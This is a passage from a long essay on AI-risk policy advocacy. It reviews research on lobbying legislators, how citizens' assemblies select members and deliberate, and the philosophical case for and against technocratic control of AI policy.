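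A small experiment can't reproduce real lobbying campaigns, which involve many groups over many years. Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, used congressional voting records instead. They modelled each vote as depending on the bill's general popularity, its fit with the legislator's ideology, and the balance of groups lobbying that legislator for and against it. They found the largest effect on healthcare, where 10 per cent more groups lobbying in favour was associated with a 0.2 percentage point higher chance of a yes vote. By the same formula, doubling the number of groups would correspond to an increase of about 1.3 points. The effect on environmental votes was about half as large, and the effect on immigration votes could have been zero.

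These figures come from statistical modelling of lobbying that wasn't randomly assigned. American lobbyists don't have to disclose which legislators they meet, so Serlin and You inferred the contacts from the lobbyists' campaign donations. This method probably misses most of the people who brief legislators about AI risk, who are often campaigners who haven't made donations.

### Changing the law

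Hjort and colleagues' second experiment tested whether giving mayors information changed policy. At a convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Several trials had shown that such letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned the town halls to ask whether they sent reminders.

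In the control group, 32 per cent of mayors adopted the policy. Attending the session raised the chance of adoption by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised adoption by about 4 points. Even so, this was a large effect for a 45-minute session. Hjort and colleagues note that the policy was cheap, easy and uncontroversial, and that the mayors trusted the host. They can't rule out that a recommendation alone would have worked as well. A Brazilian mayor also has considerable power to adopt such a policy, whereas a backbench MP can't adopt one alone.

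*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organisations' positions on each bill are public. Lobbying did not win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. It predicted outcomes best when groups lobbied against a bill. The data are observational, so this may partly reflect groups' skill at spotting bills that would fail anyway. Still, if opposing bills is generally more effective than supporting them, advocates of new AI rules are at a disadvantage to companies that only need to keep a bill off the agenda.

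### Help for allies

An older observation about lobbying may explain why briefings so rarely change positions in these studies. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their job were to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists' main job is to help these allies do more.

A legislator cares about more issues than the office's staff have time to work on. A lobbyist who supplies research, counts likely votes or drafts an amendment reduces the work needed to make progress on an issue they share, without changing the legislator's opinions. If the lobbyist provides material for a speech the legislator was going to give anyway, most of the time saved may go to other priorities. But if the lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, an aide may drop other work to develop it,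 which shifts the office's effort towards the lobbyist's issue. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, where the recipient has to put in some money too.

This theory and its two main rivals lead to different expectations about AI briefings:

- If lobbying is an exchange of favours for votes, a briefing from a group with no money or voters to offer should change little. Donors should aim at opponents and waverers, since allies would vote the right way for nothing.
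- If lobbying is persuasion, briefings should have the most effect on legislators who are undecided, and more when they can check what they hear.
- If lobbying is help for allies, briefings should do little for the undecided. Legislators who are already worried about AI should table more questions and amendments, while their votes stay much the same.

The small effects that Serlin and You found suggest that lobbying mostly helps politicians who already agree, and persuades only a little. ControlAI's campaign seems to have done both. A high share of the politicians who met its staff went on to sign, which looks like persuasion, although there was no control group. Its work on Alex Sobel's emergency shutdown amendment looks like help, since Sobel was already a supporter.

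Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to leave uncommitted legislators alone, because help given to them may be wasted. They allow for persuasion under conditions they call relatively uncommon. A campaign on an unfamiliar subject plausibly meets those conditions, because it starts with hardly any allies to help. It has to persuade some legislators first, and the experiments suggest that it should then spend more of its time on those it has persuaded.

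### Whose preferences become policy?

Some researchers study whose preferences end up as policy, without tracing the individual steps. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared US policy with the preferences of three groups: citizens with median incomes, citizens at the 90th percentile of income, and powerful interest groups. In their 2014 article, they reported that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence. After accounting for the preferences of both, they found that average citizens had little or no influence.

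Average citizens may often get the policies they want even if their views have no separate effect, because affluent citizens may want the same policies. When both groups want the same thing and get it, the statistics can't show whose wishes counted. Researchers can separate the groups' influence only in cases where they differ. This makes the estimates less certain, and small errors in measuring opinion can shift the credit from one group to the other.

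Serlin and You also object that Gilens and Page used the positions of 42 interest groups, while more than 10,000 register to lobby the federal government each year. Gilens and Page also studied national outcomes, which can't show whether lobbying pulls particular legislators away from their voters. Serlin and You tested this directly. They found that conservative groups tended to lobby the representatives of conservative districts, and that lobbying on the whole moved votes very slightly towards local opinion. In an earlier draft, they found an exception on trade, where pro-business groups lobbied the representatives of protectionist conservative districts and weakened the link between those representatives and their voters.

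Research outside the US is also mixed. Becher and Stegmueller's *Organized Interests and the Mechanisms behind Unequal Representation in Legislatures* lists studies from Europe and Latin America in which legislators responded more to the rich, and one that found otherwise. In an experiment with Danish and Dutch politicians, public opinion strongly affected how they intended to vote, while interest groups mainly reinforced the views of those who already agreed with them. A Swiss study found that legislators were more likely to vote against their constituents if industry associations lobbied them, and less likely to if environmental and similar groups did. AI safety groups would like to see themselves as similar to the environmental groups, and polls give some support for that view.

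On this evidence public opinion is not powerless, but an assembly's recommendations may still need organised backers.

### What carries over to AI risk

The findings about access and staff time probably apply best to AI policy. Legislative offices are short of time whatever the subject, and the understaffed MPs whom García Martínez briefs are much like Hall and Deardorff's legislators. Donors probably get better access on AI too, at least in the US, but British offices may react differently to a mention of donations.

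The failures of persuasion may not carry over to AI. Veterans' benefits and student aid are familiar subjects, and a state legislator probably knows roughly where they stand on them before a lobbyist arrives. Many legislators have no such position on losing control of AI, so the same half-hour could move them further. This difference may not last, because AI may become more like the subjects in the existing experiments once parties take sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Schiff, 2025) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in three of those states, because early AI policymaking in the US looked bipartisan and it was no longer clear that it would stay so.

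An unfamiliar subject can also make persuasion harder. In one standard theory of lobbying, legislators discount unverifiable claims from people whose goals they consider extreme. A request to ban superintelligence may sound extreme to an MP who has only just heard of it. Verifiable evidence and repeated contact should help, which is an argument for CeSIA's patient approach and for demonstrations that MPs can watch.

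The Brazilian tax letter experiment is the least useful guide to AI policy, because rules for frontier AI are expensive and contested, companies lobby against them, and no trials have shown that they work.

### How to test an AI briefing

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised briefings on AI risk and then tracked what legislators believed or did. A campaign like ControlAI could run such a test fairly easily by choosing the order of its meetings at random, since its staff can't meet every MP at once.

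The researchers could start with 600 MPs who have not yet taken a position and pair those with the same party and similar seniority and past interest in technology. They could then invite one MP from each pair to a briefing now and the other a year later. In a larger version, some MPs would hear the same content from a neutral parliamentary researcher, to test whether legislators distrust the campaigner or the message. Others would get a briefing plus help with drafting questions and amendments, to compare persuasion with practical help.

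The researchers would record who attended each meeting. Some months later, a polling firm with no visible link to the campaign would ask all 600 MPs about AI among other subjects. MPs' signatures, speeches, parliamentary questions and votes are already public.

If 10 per cent of the MPs in the waiting group signed a statement during the year, a comparison of 300 invited MPs with 300 waiting MPs could reliably detect an increase of about 8 points. But if only a third of the invited MPs accepted, the meeting would have to raise the chance of signing by about 24 points among those who attended to produce that difference. ControlAI's record makes an effect of that size conceivable, but a much smaller one would be easy to miss.

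MPs also talk to one another. If briefed MPs win over colleagues on the waiting list, as some of ControlAI's supporters might, comparing the two groups will understate the effect of the briefings. The researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of colleagues, such as the members of a select committee, to the same group, though this would make the result less precise.

Even a perfect version of this experiment couldn't measure an effect on the law, because all 600 MPs sit in the same parliament. To do that, researchers would need many governments that can each adopt a rule on AI, comparable to the municipalities Hjort and colleagues studied. The American states are the obvious candidates, but there are only 50, and a state can't negotiate an international agreement.

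## How a citizens' assembly works and what its members learn

Members of a citizens' assembly spend at least four full days on their subject, often spread over several months, according to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers. A legislator who agrees to hear about AI risk may give it half an hour. The guide allows at least two months to win a public authority's commitment and design the process, and about two more to select members by lottery. An assembly on AI that a minister approved today would start work in about four months and report later.

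### Setting the question and inviting people

The authority that commissions an assembly first sets its remit. According to Involve, Climate Assembly UK had to recommend how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Its members were not asked whether Britain should have that target. A narrow question like this produces advice that a government can use, but it takes the most contested decision away from the members.

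The authority then usually hires someone else to run the lottery and the meetings. Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, reviews 289 deliberative processes that the OECD recorded up to October 2019. Private firms that specialise in participation ran 37 per cent of them and non-profit organisations ran 29 per cent. Authorities use outside organisers because people with a stake in the outcome should not choose the members or the evidence. By that rule, a campaign group or an AI company could pay for an assembly on AI but should not help run it.

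Organisers next send thousands of invitations to randomly chosen people. Practitioners told Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues that typically only 2 to 5 per cent of those invited are willing to take part (*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, 2020). Because people decide for themselves whether to accept, those who do are not a random sample of the population.

### Correcting for who volunteers

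Suppose that 40 per cent of people worry about AI, and that worried people are twice as likely to accept an invitation. Of 10,000 letters, about 4,000 reach worried people, and 4 per cent of them accept. The other 6,000 reach people who aren't worried, and 2 per cent of them accept. That gives 160 worried volunteers and 120 others, so 57 per cent of the pool is worried. If the organisers drew 100 members from this pool at random, most of the assembly would probably be worried about AI at the start, even though most of the country isn't.

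A quota on attitudes corrects this. The organisers ask volunteers how worried they are, using the same wording as a good national survey, and reserve 40 places for the worried and 60 for the rest. A worried person who gets a letter has a 4 per cent chance of volunteering and then a 25 per cent chance of being drawn (40 places for 160 volunteers), so their overall chance of getting a place is 1 per cent. Anyone else who gets a letter has a 2 per cent chance of volunteering and then a 50 per cent chance of being drawn, which also comes to 1 per cent.

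Flanigan and colleagues use a more general version of the same correction. If *k* is the number of places and *q* is a person's chance of accepting an invitation, then

chance of a volunteer being drawn = *k* × (1/*q*) ÷ (the sum of 1/*q* over all volunteers)

In the example, 1/*q* is 25 for the worried and 50 for the others, and the sum is 10,000, which gives the same 25 and 50 per cent. Organisers can't observe *q* directly, so Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing a real panel's volunteers with survey data on the whole population.

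Quotas on age, sex, education and region correct a skew in attitudes only as far as attitudes follow those traits, so they aren't enough on their own. But if there are also quotas on attitudes, volunteers can lie about their opinions. In the example, a worried person would double their chance of a place by claiming not to be worried. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) deals with selection methods that limit what anyone can gain by lying. An attitude quota also fixes only the number of unworried members, and those who volunteer may be more curious about AI, or trust the government more, than the unworried people who threw the letter away.

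A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, so organisers use software to find a panel that meets them all. Widely used programs make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that these programs choose from only a few possible panels, so some people's selection depends heavily on who else is chosen. They propose giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Organisers could do this by drawing whole panels at random until one met the quotas, but that would take far too long. The paper's faster algorithm gives the same result and worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries. When De Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quota, such as age, their method was also more likely than the current programs to balance that category by chance. This would be useful for AI, where organisers can't know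 in advance every attitude that will matter.

Even a perfect lottery leaves some error. The 95 per cent margin for a random sample of 100 is about ten percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100)). A quota removes the error for the trait it covers, but not for members' opinions on, say, a licensing scheme for AI developers. If 55 of 100 members support the scheme, another assembly that heard the same evidence could easily have rejected it. The true uncertainty is probably larger than ten points, because members influence one another and a few persuasive people can change many votes. A government can therefore rely much more on an 80–20 vote than on a 55–45 one.

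### From evidence to recommendations

Assembly members spend the first part of their time together learning. Organisers choose speakers and prepare written material, usually with help from an advisory group of people who disagree about the subject.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, is a well-documented example of this stage and the next. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) how 523 American voters spent a long weekend considering 47 policy proposals in five areas. The briefing papers gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and experts with opposing views checked them. Participants discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with trained moderators who raised neglected arguments and kept their own opinions to themselves. Each group agreed on questions and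 put them to a panel of experts with competing views in front of all the participants. Neutral fact-checkers answered further questions.

A deliberative poll ends when participants fill in a second confidential questionnaire, whereas an assembly has to write recommendations. Small groups usually draft these, facilitators merge the drafts that overlap, and the whole assembly amends the text and votes on each item. The final report gives the recommendations with their vote counts, and often the reasons and any minority views. Drafting lets members propose ideas that the organisers never thought of, but it also gives fluent writers and facilitators with opinions a chance to sway the result.

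### Four formats compared

| Format | Size | Length | Output | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 250 | Several days or weekends | Recommendations, usually voted on | €1.8 million |
| Citizens' jury | Usually 12 to 25 | About four days | Joint recommendations | €67,000 |
| Consensus conference | About 14 | Preparatory weekends, then a few days in public | Agreed written report | No data |
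| Deliberative poll | About 500 | A long weekend | Survey answers before and after | No data |

The costs are Česnulaitytė's averages. The jury category also includes larger "citizens' panels", which raise its average size to 34 people. The average for assemblies is based on six cases at most, and DemocracyNext says a small local assembly can cost as little as €23,000, so an event's scale probably affects its cost more than its format does. The figure of 500 for a deliberative poll comes from Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*.

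On these averages, one assembly costs as much as 27 juries. A funder interested in AI might learn more from ten juries in different towns than from one assembly, because if all ten reached the same conclusion, it would be unlikely to be the result of chance or one forceful member. The assembly would probably get more attention from ministers, though.

### What members learn

Members of minipublics usually learn from taking part. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* draws on 66 studies from 24 countries and reports that assemblies reliably increase members' knowledge, skills and confidence that they can take part in politics. People Powered promotes public participation, but less partisan reviews also find that members learn. A meta-analysis of 100 quantitative studies from 1980 to 2020 found knowledge gains among members of minipublics, and CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies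 to shape climate policy* (2025), which reviews 25 academic publications on national climate assemblies, concludes that taking part can increase knowledge of climate change.

A stricter test is whether members can produce accurate information for others. In Citizens' Initiative Reviews, panels of American voters spend four or five days studying a measure that will appear on the ballot, then write a one-page guide to it. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pools experiments on 13 of these reviews, with 10,872 respondents. Respondents were randomly shown the guide or not, and all of them answered true-or-false questions about the measure. Reading the guide improved people's answers by similar amounts in most social groups, and slightly less among ethnic minorities and in some income brackets. The panels must have understood the measures fairly well to write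 guides that informed other voters.

Members also change their minds. At America in One Room, 26 of the 47 proposals had sharply divided Republicans from Democrats beforehand. The two parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of these, and on 19 the change was statistically significant. Support among Republicans for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Among Democrats, support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62 to 21 per cent. A comparison group of 844 voters who stayed at home hardly changed. (James Fishkin, who led the research, invented the deliberative poll.)

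These shifts are unusually large. Across 21 deliberative polls on many subjects, the average participant moved about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Many of those moves cancelled out, so average opinion on an issue shifted by about nine points.

Several findings suggest that learning and argument cause at least part of the change in opinion. In deliberative polls that separated reading from discussion, people who only received the information changed their views little or not at all. By contrast, the Brazilian officials revised their estimates after reading a single trial result, though they were guessing a number rather than choosing a policy. Lindell cites studies in which people who knew less to begin with changed their opinions more. Analyses of a long series of deliberative polls suggest that the people who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the overall shift,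 so the people who change their minds may typically be those who arrive knowing little and learn a lot. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also links changes of opinion to people taking up well-reasoned arguments.

The new opinions may not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later, in July. Their average score on immigration, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), had dropped from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was now back up to 4.01. Across the five areas, the remaining changes largely disappeared when participants were compared with the group that had stayed at home. Effects on whether and how people voted did last until the election. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a consultation needs only people's considered judgement at the time, and that participants had gone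 home to an unusually bitter campaign. This is a fair defence of the recommendations, but an AI campaigner shouldn't expect former members to keep defending a policy for years.

Results from Climate Assembly UK suggest the opposite. Involve found that the share of members who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 46 to 57 per cent during the assembly, then to 72 per cent a year after it ended and 74 per cent two years after its report. These surveys had no comparison group, so concern may have risen for reasons unrelated to the assembly, and the members who still answered two years later may have been the most engaged. An assembly that lasts for months might also affect its members more than a weekend event would.

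### Do diverse groups reason better than experts?

Some theorists go further and argue that a varied group of ordinary people can solve problems better than a group of experts who are similar to one another. Hélène Landemore argued for this in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*, based partly on a theorem that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004.

In Hong and Page's model, each person searches for the best option by a fixed method and sometimes gets stuck at an inferior one. In a group, someone else then takes over from there. Suppose there are four options, from A (the best) to D (the worst). Two experts with the same training get stuck only at B. An amateur gets stuck at C and D, but can see that A is better than B. Either expert does better alone than the amateur, but the two experts together can never get past B, while one expert and the amateur always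 reach A. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group from a big pool of problem-solvers will beat a group of the best individuals in that pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conditions assume most of the conclusion. The model's top performers are in effect copies of one person, so adding more of them doesn't help, while the random group is large enough to include someone who can make progress wherever the others get stuck. Real experts differ from one another, and a ministry can put a computer scientist, a security specialist and a lawyer on the same panel.

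The model also requires everyone to agree on which option is better as soon as somebody points it out. People disagree about AI partly because they want different things, and most of them could not tell whether a new test for deceptive behaviour was better than the old one. In later simulations, the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the advantage of diversity depends on the kind of problem. Skilled groups do better than diverse ones when a method that works on one part of a problem tends to work on the rest. Finally, a lottery with quotas for age and region guarantees varied backgrounds, which may or may not bring varied ways of solving problems.

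So the theorem is a reason to put different kinds of people on an expert panel, but it gives little support to the claim that 100 lay members would beat ten well-chosen specialists at finding a flaw in a safety test. The case for diversity is stronger where members contribute their own knowledge, such as how AI is changing their work or what they would give up to reduce a risk.

### Steering, pressure and unequal voices

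Members usually do not choose the experts they depend on. This is a serious problem for AI, because specialists disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and five speakers from the same camp would make the recommendations predictable. The main safeguards are an independent organiser, an advisory group with opposing views, and time for members to ask their own questions. America in One Room offers some indirect evidence that these safeguards work. Average opinion moved left in four policy areas and right on the economy, whereas a consistently slanted programme would probably have moved opinion the same way in all five. A sceptic could reply that opinion on all five polarised immigration proposals became more sympathetic to immigrants, perhaps because of the material. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning different line-ups of experts to different groups and comparing the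 results.

The remit can steer members just as much, especially if the question is only how to make superintelligence safe. Organisers can reduce this problem by having people from opposing sides agree on the wording, and by telling members that they may reject the question's premise. There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Skarzauskiene and Maciuliene (2025) write in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Climate Assemblies* that systematic methods for evaluating such assemblies are underdeveloped. Several cheap juries would help here too, because organisers could give them all the same evidence but give half of them a different question.

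Among the doubts about citizens' assemblies, group pressure is the best studied. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes, because members mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour and want to fit in. Deliberative polls try to prevent this by mixing groups at random, providing balanced briefing papers, and collecting opinions through secret questionnaires, never by a show of hands. The 21 polls mentioned above provide 2,601 cases of one small group discussing one issue. The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45 per cent of these cases. Members' views became more alike in about 60 per cent, but usually by very little.

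An assembly that negotiates a shared text loses some of this protection, although a secret ballot on the final wording would restore part of it. More time may also help. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) finds, across 22 minipublics, that members reasoned better when group-building activities came before long deliberation. Even so, members who end up in the minority may leave resentful. At one citizens' assembly on climate, sceptics' attitudes became more populist over the course of the day.

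Confident, well-educated members may also talk more than others, though they don't necessarily win the group over. In the same 21 polls, groups moved towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time. That evidence concerns final opinions, and somebody who never got a turn to speak may still have had a useful point. Experiments by the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women spoke much less than men when they were a small minority in a group that decided by majority vote. The gap closed when such a group had to decide unanimously, or when a group that voted included many women. When organisers assign people to tables, they can therefore avoid putting only one or two women in a group of men that will decide by majority vote.

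## Should experts decide? The arguments for and against technocracy

If ten well-chosen specialists would find a flaw in a safety test sooner than 100 assembly members would, a sceptic may wonder why the assembly should have any say over AI. Technocracy means rule, or the final say on a matter, by people chosen for their expertise. Hardly anyone defends it for everything a government does, but it has serious defenders where a subject is both technical and dangerous. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

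1. Some political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know the answers better than others do.
3. Wrong answers to these questions can be catastrophic.
4. So the people who know better should decide.

Most critics of technocracy accept that some answers to policy questions are better than others. For example, a limit on training AI models will either keep companies from building a dangerous one or fail to, however many people voted for it. The critics dispute whether anyone knows the better answers well enough, and whether knowing them would give that person the right to decide.

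### Can ordinary citizens know enough?

In *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann describes a remote island whose English, French and German residents learned in mid-September 1914 that their countries had been at war for six weeks. Until the mail steamer came, they had been acting on an outdated picture of the world. Lippmann thought voters are usually in a similar position.

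In *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann argues that democratic theory expects people to have an informed opinion on every public question, which is impossible. One civics textbook covered 12 city problems in 11 pages, but gave readers no way to decide whether to spend their time on Brooklyn's subways or a railway in Manchuria. In Lippmann's view, voters can't draft or carry out a policy. They can only support or oppose the people who do, and many don't even do that. In Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, about half of the 1.4 million eligible people voted.

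This argument is weaker support for technocracy than it may seem. Lippmann followed public affairs for a living, but he admits that he could not keep up and had never met a president or professor who could. The distinction that matters to him is between insiders, who deal with a matter directly, and outsiders. A leading AI researcher is an insider on training models but may be an outsider on how a regulator works or what a ban would do to hospitals.

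Lippmann's complaint is also mostly that people lack time and attention. An assembly solves much of this problem for its members by giving them several days to study a single question, but not for the millions who don't take part.

In his 1926 lectures *The Public and Its Problems*, the philosopher John Dewey replied that the main difficulty was forming a community, more than a lack of information. People affected by the same decisions often don't realise they share a problem, and have nowhere to discuss it. Dewey was happy for experts to establish the facts. But he argued that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it, and that experts who never hear from the public will come to serve their own interests.

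The shoe comparison suits harms people already feel, such as losing work to AI or seeing a child become dependent on a chatbot. It is less useful for loss of control over AI, because nobody has experienced that yet. Citizens can say what they would give up to avoid such an event, but they can learn little from their own experience about how it would begin.

### What nuclear experts could not settle

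Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that could kill most people and that few understand. In a 1953 essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes, the political scientist Robert Dahl called it scarcely debatable that democratic processes did not work effectively on atomic energy policy. But in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture delivered in Chile, Dahl (1985) rejects the alternative, which he calls guardianship: rule by a qualified minority, as Plato proposed. True guardians would need technical knowledge, moral understanding, and enough virtue to pursue the public good instead of their own.

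Dahl's main argument is that nuclear strategy depends on moral questions, such as whether it is right to threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, whether a country should retaliate once its own cities are destroyed, and whether surrender would ever be better. Physicists and generals have no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspects that their work may dull their moral sense.

Experts also made technical mistakes. When the US put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting a return to single warheads. In 1982 the warning centre of North America's air defence command still lacked a reliable emergency power supply. These examples show that highly trained people can make basic mistakes in their own field, but not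 how often they do, since Dahl doesn't count the cases where experts were right and common sense was wrong.

Dahl also points out that expertise can't settle which risks to accept, using an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In it, a new flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain 200, but when the researchers describe the same options in terms of deaths, most choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so comparing expected lives saved can't show which is right.

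The same problem arises with AI. Suppose experts agree that one policy carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and another a 10 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity. The expected share of people killed is the same:

0.01 × 1 = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Someone who cares most about the survival of the species will choose the second policy, while someone who cares most about avoiding any mass death may choose the first, which has a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody. The experts' job is to supply the numbers, and people who accept those numbers can still disagree about which policy to choose.

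AI experts don't agree on the numbers. Dahl cites a review which found that in many fields experts forecast no better than laypeople, or only slightly better. This weakens the claim that some people know the answers, at least when the answers are forecasts. Experts may still know more about narrower matters, such as whether a particular model can write working malware.

### Does knowing better give anyone the right to decide?

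The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that if some people know better than others, on values as well as facts, this should affect who holds power. Just as a defendant can fairly object to a verdict from jurors who slept through the evidence, he argues, citizens can fairly object to laws imposed by an ignorant electorate. Brennan therefore defends trying epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge. It could mean extra votes for those who pass a test, or an expert council that can veto laws but can't make them.

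The philosopher David Estlund had already set out this kind of argument and identified the gap in it in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Estlund accepts that political decisions can be right or wrong and that some people are better judges of them, but it doesn't follow that those people may give everyone else orders. He answers the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor who is right about a patient's diet still has no right to force the patient to follow it.

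Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. Even if educated people know more on average, they may share biases of class or race that cancel out the benefit. Others can reasonably suspect such a bias even if they can't prove it. On AI, they would have an obvious reason to suspect one, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that sell them.

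Brennan can reply that he is only denying authority to the incompetent, not giving it to experts. But somebody has to decide. If a test removes most voters, those who remain rule over the rest and need the justification Estlund asks for.

The danger of catastrophe may sometimes give experts authority over people who haven't consented to it. In one of Estlund's examples, a flight attendant takes charge after a crash landing and tells a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund concludes that the attendant has authority over him whether or not he agrees. But everyone in that example can see that there is an emergency, while the people who want emergency powers over AI disagree with other experts about whether there is one. Experts can also make catastrophic errors, so high stakes are a reason to want some way of removing them from power.

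### The case for the many

Estlund's objection would hold even if experts were right more often than everyone else. Landemore argues that they aren't, based on the theorem about diverse groups and an older result by the Marquis de Condorcet.

Condorcet supposed that each voter independently has the same chance of choosing the better of two options. If that chance is 55 per cent, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. If five experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of the panel will be right about 94 per cent of the time, so a large enough crowd of mediocre judges is more reliable than a small panel of good ones.

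The result reverses if voters are slightly worse than a coin toss. If each of 101 voters has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and a larger crowd does worse. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that voters are probably right less than half the time on many important issues, including existential risk. They add that the right answer is often not on the ballot. The assumption that voters judge independently fails too. If 101 assembly members all rely on the same three speakers, their votes carry about as much information as the speakers' opinions.

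Landemore has another argument that doesn't depend on these percentages. Nobody knows which problems a government will face in ten years, so nobody can pick today the people whose knowledge will matter, and it is safer to include everyone. This argument works well for a parliament, which has to deal with whatever comes up, but badly for a body with one narrow technical task. AI risk policy falls somewhere between the two, because the subject is known in advance but its effects on work, war and family life are not.

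### The hard case of central banks

Dahl accepts delegation because voters in a democracy can hand a task to officials and later take it back. Under guardianship, they give up their authority permanently and could regain it only by revolution. Independent central banks complicate the case against technocracy because their officials are unelected, hold delegated power and appear to have succeeded.

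Britain's system for setting interest rates is a clear example of experts deciding within limits set by politicians. In 1997 the government let the Bank of England set rates, and a law passed the next year gave this power to a nine-member committee. The chancellor, an elected politician, still sets the goal, currently 2 per cent inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can take back control of interest rates in an emergency, and parliament can repeal the law.

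Elsewhere the experts have more say over the goal. The US Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 per cent inflation. The European Central Bank also chose its own definition of price stability, and changing its mandate requires a treaty amendment that every EU member accepts. This arrangement comes closer to the permanent surrender that Dahl feared.

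Governments delegate interest rates to independent central banks because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. Businesses and workers learn to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets more inflation without lasting gains in employment. In 1993, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had had lower inflation since the 1950s, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment.

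Whether independence caused the low inflation is less certain. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries with powerful financial sectors tend to get an independent central bank and low inflation because bankers want both. Early studies found no link between legal independence and inflation in poorer countries, where governments often ignored the law, but a 2020 study by Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, using more countries and later data, did find one. Inflation can also rise sharply in a country with an independent central bank, as it did in Britain, where it passed 11 per cent in October 2022.

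The evidence still favours central bank independence on balance, so some important decisions can reasonably be left to unelected experts. But monetary policy is unusually easy to delegate because politicians can set the goal as a single number, statisticians publish the result every month, and a bad decision can usually be reversed at the next meeting. No such number exists for the risk of losing control of AI, and the first clear evidence of failure might come too late to act on. Even central banks face value judgements that nobody delegated to them, as when their vast bond purchases after the 2008 financial crisis raised the price of assets that richer people own.

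The argument for central bank independence also concerns elections and has little to do with public ignorance. Central bankers are trained economists who don't have to win votes, and the studies can't separate the effects of their training from the effects of their independence. Members of a citizens' assembly don't face re-election either. The record of central banks therefore supports keeping some decisions away from politicians seeking re-election, but it doesn't show whether experts decide better than an informed group of citizens.

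### Whose values are in the research?

In Britain, at least, a central bank's experts work towards a goal that someone else set. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that researchers who study human extinction have largely set their own goals. In their account, the most influential work in the field combines three beliefs: that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, that effects on the very distant future matter most, and that technology should carry people beyond their present biology.

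These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp think that few people would agree, though their evidence is mostly indirect. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the first belief. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90 per cent were men. Neither survey measured what the public thinks. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they argue that it is risky to let one such view guide decisions for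 everyone.

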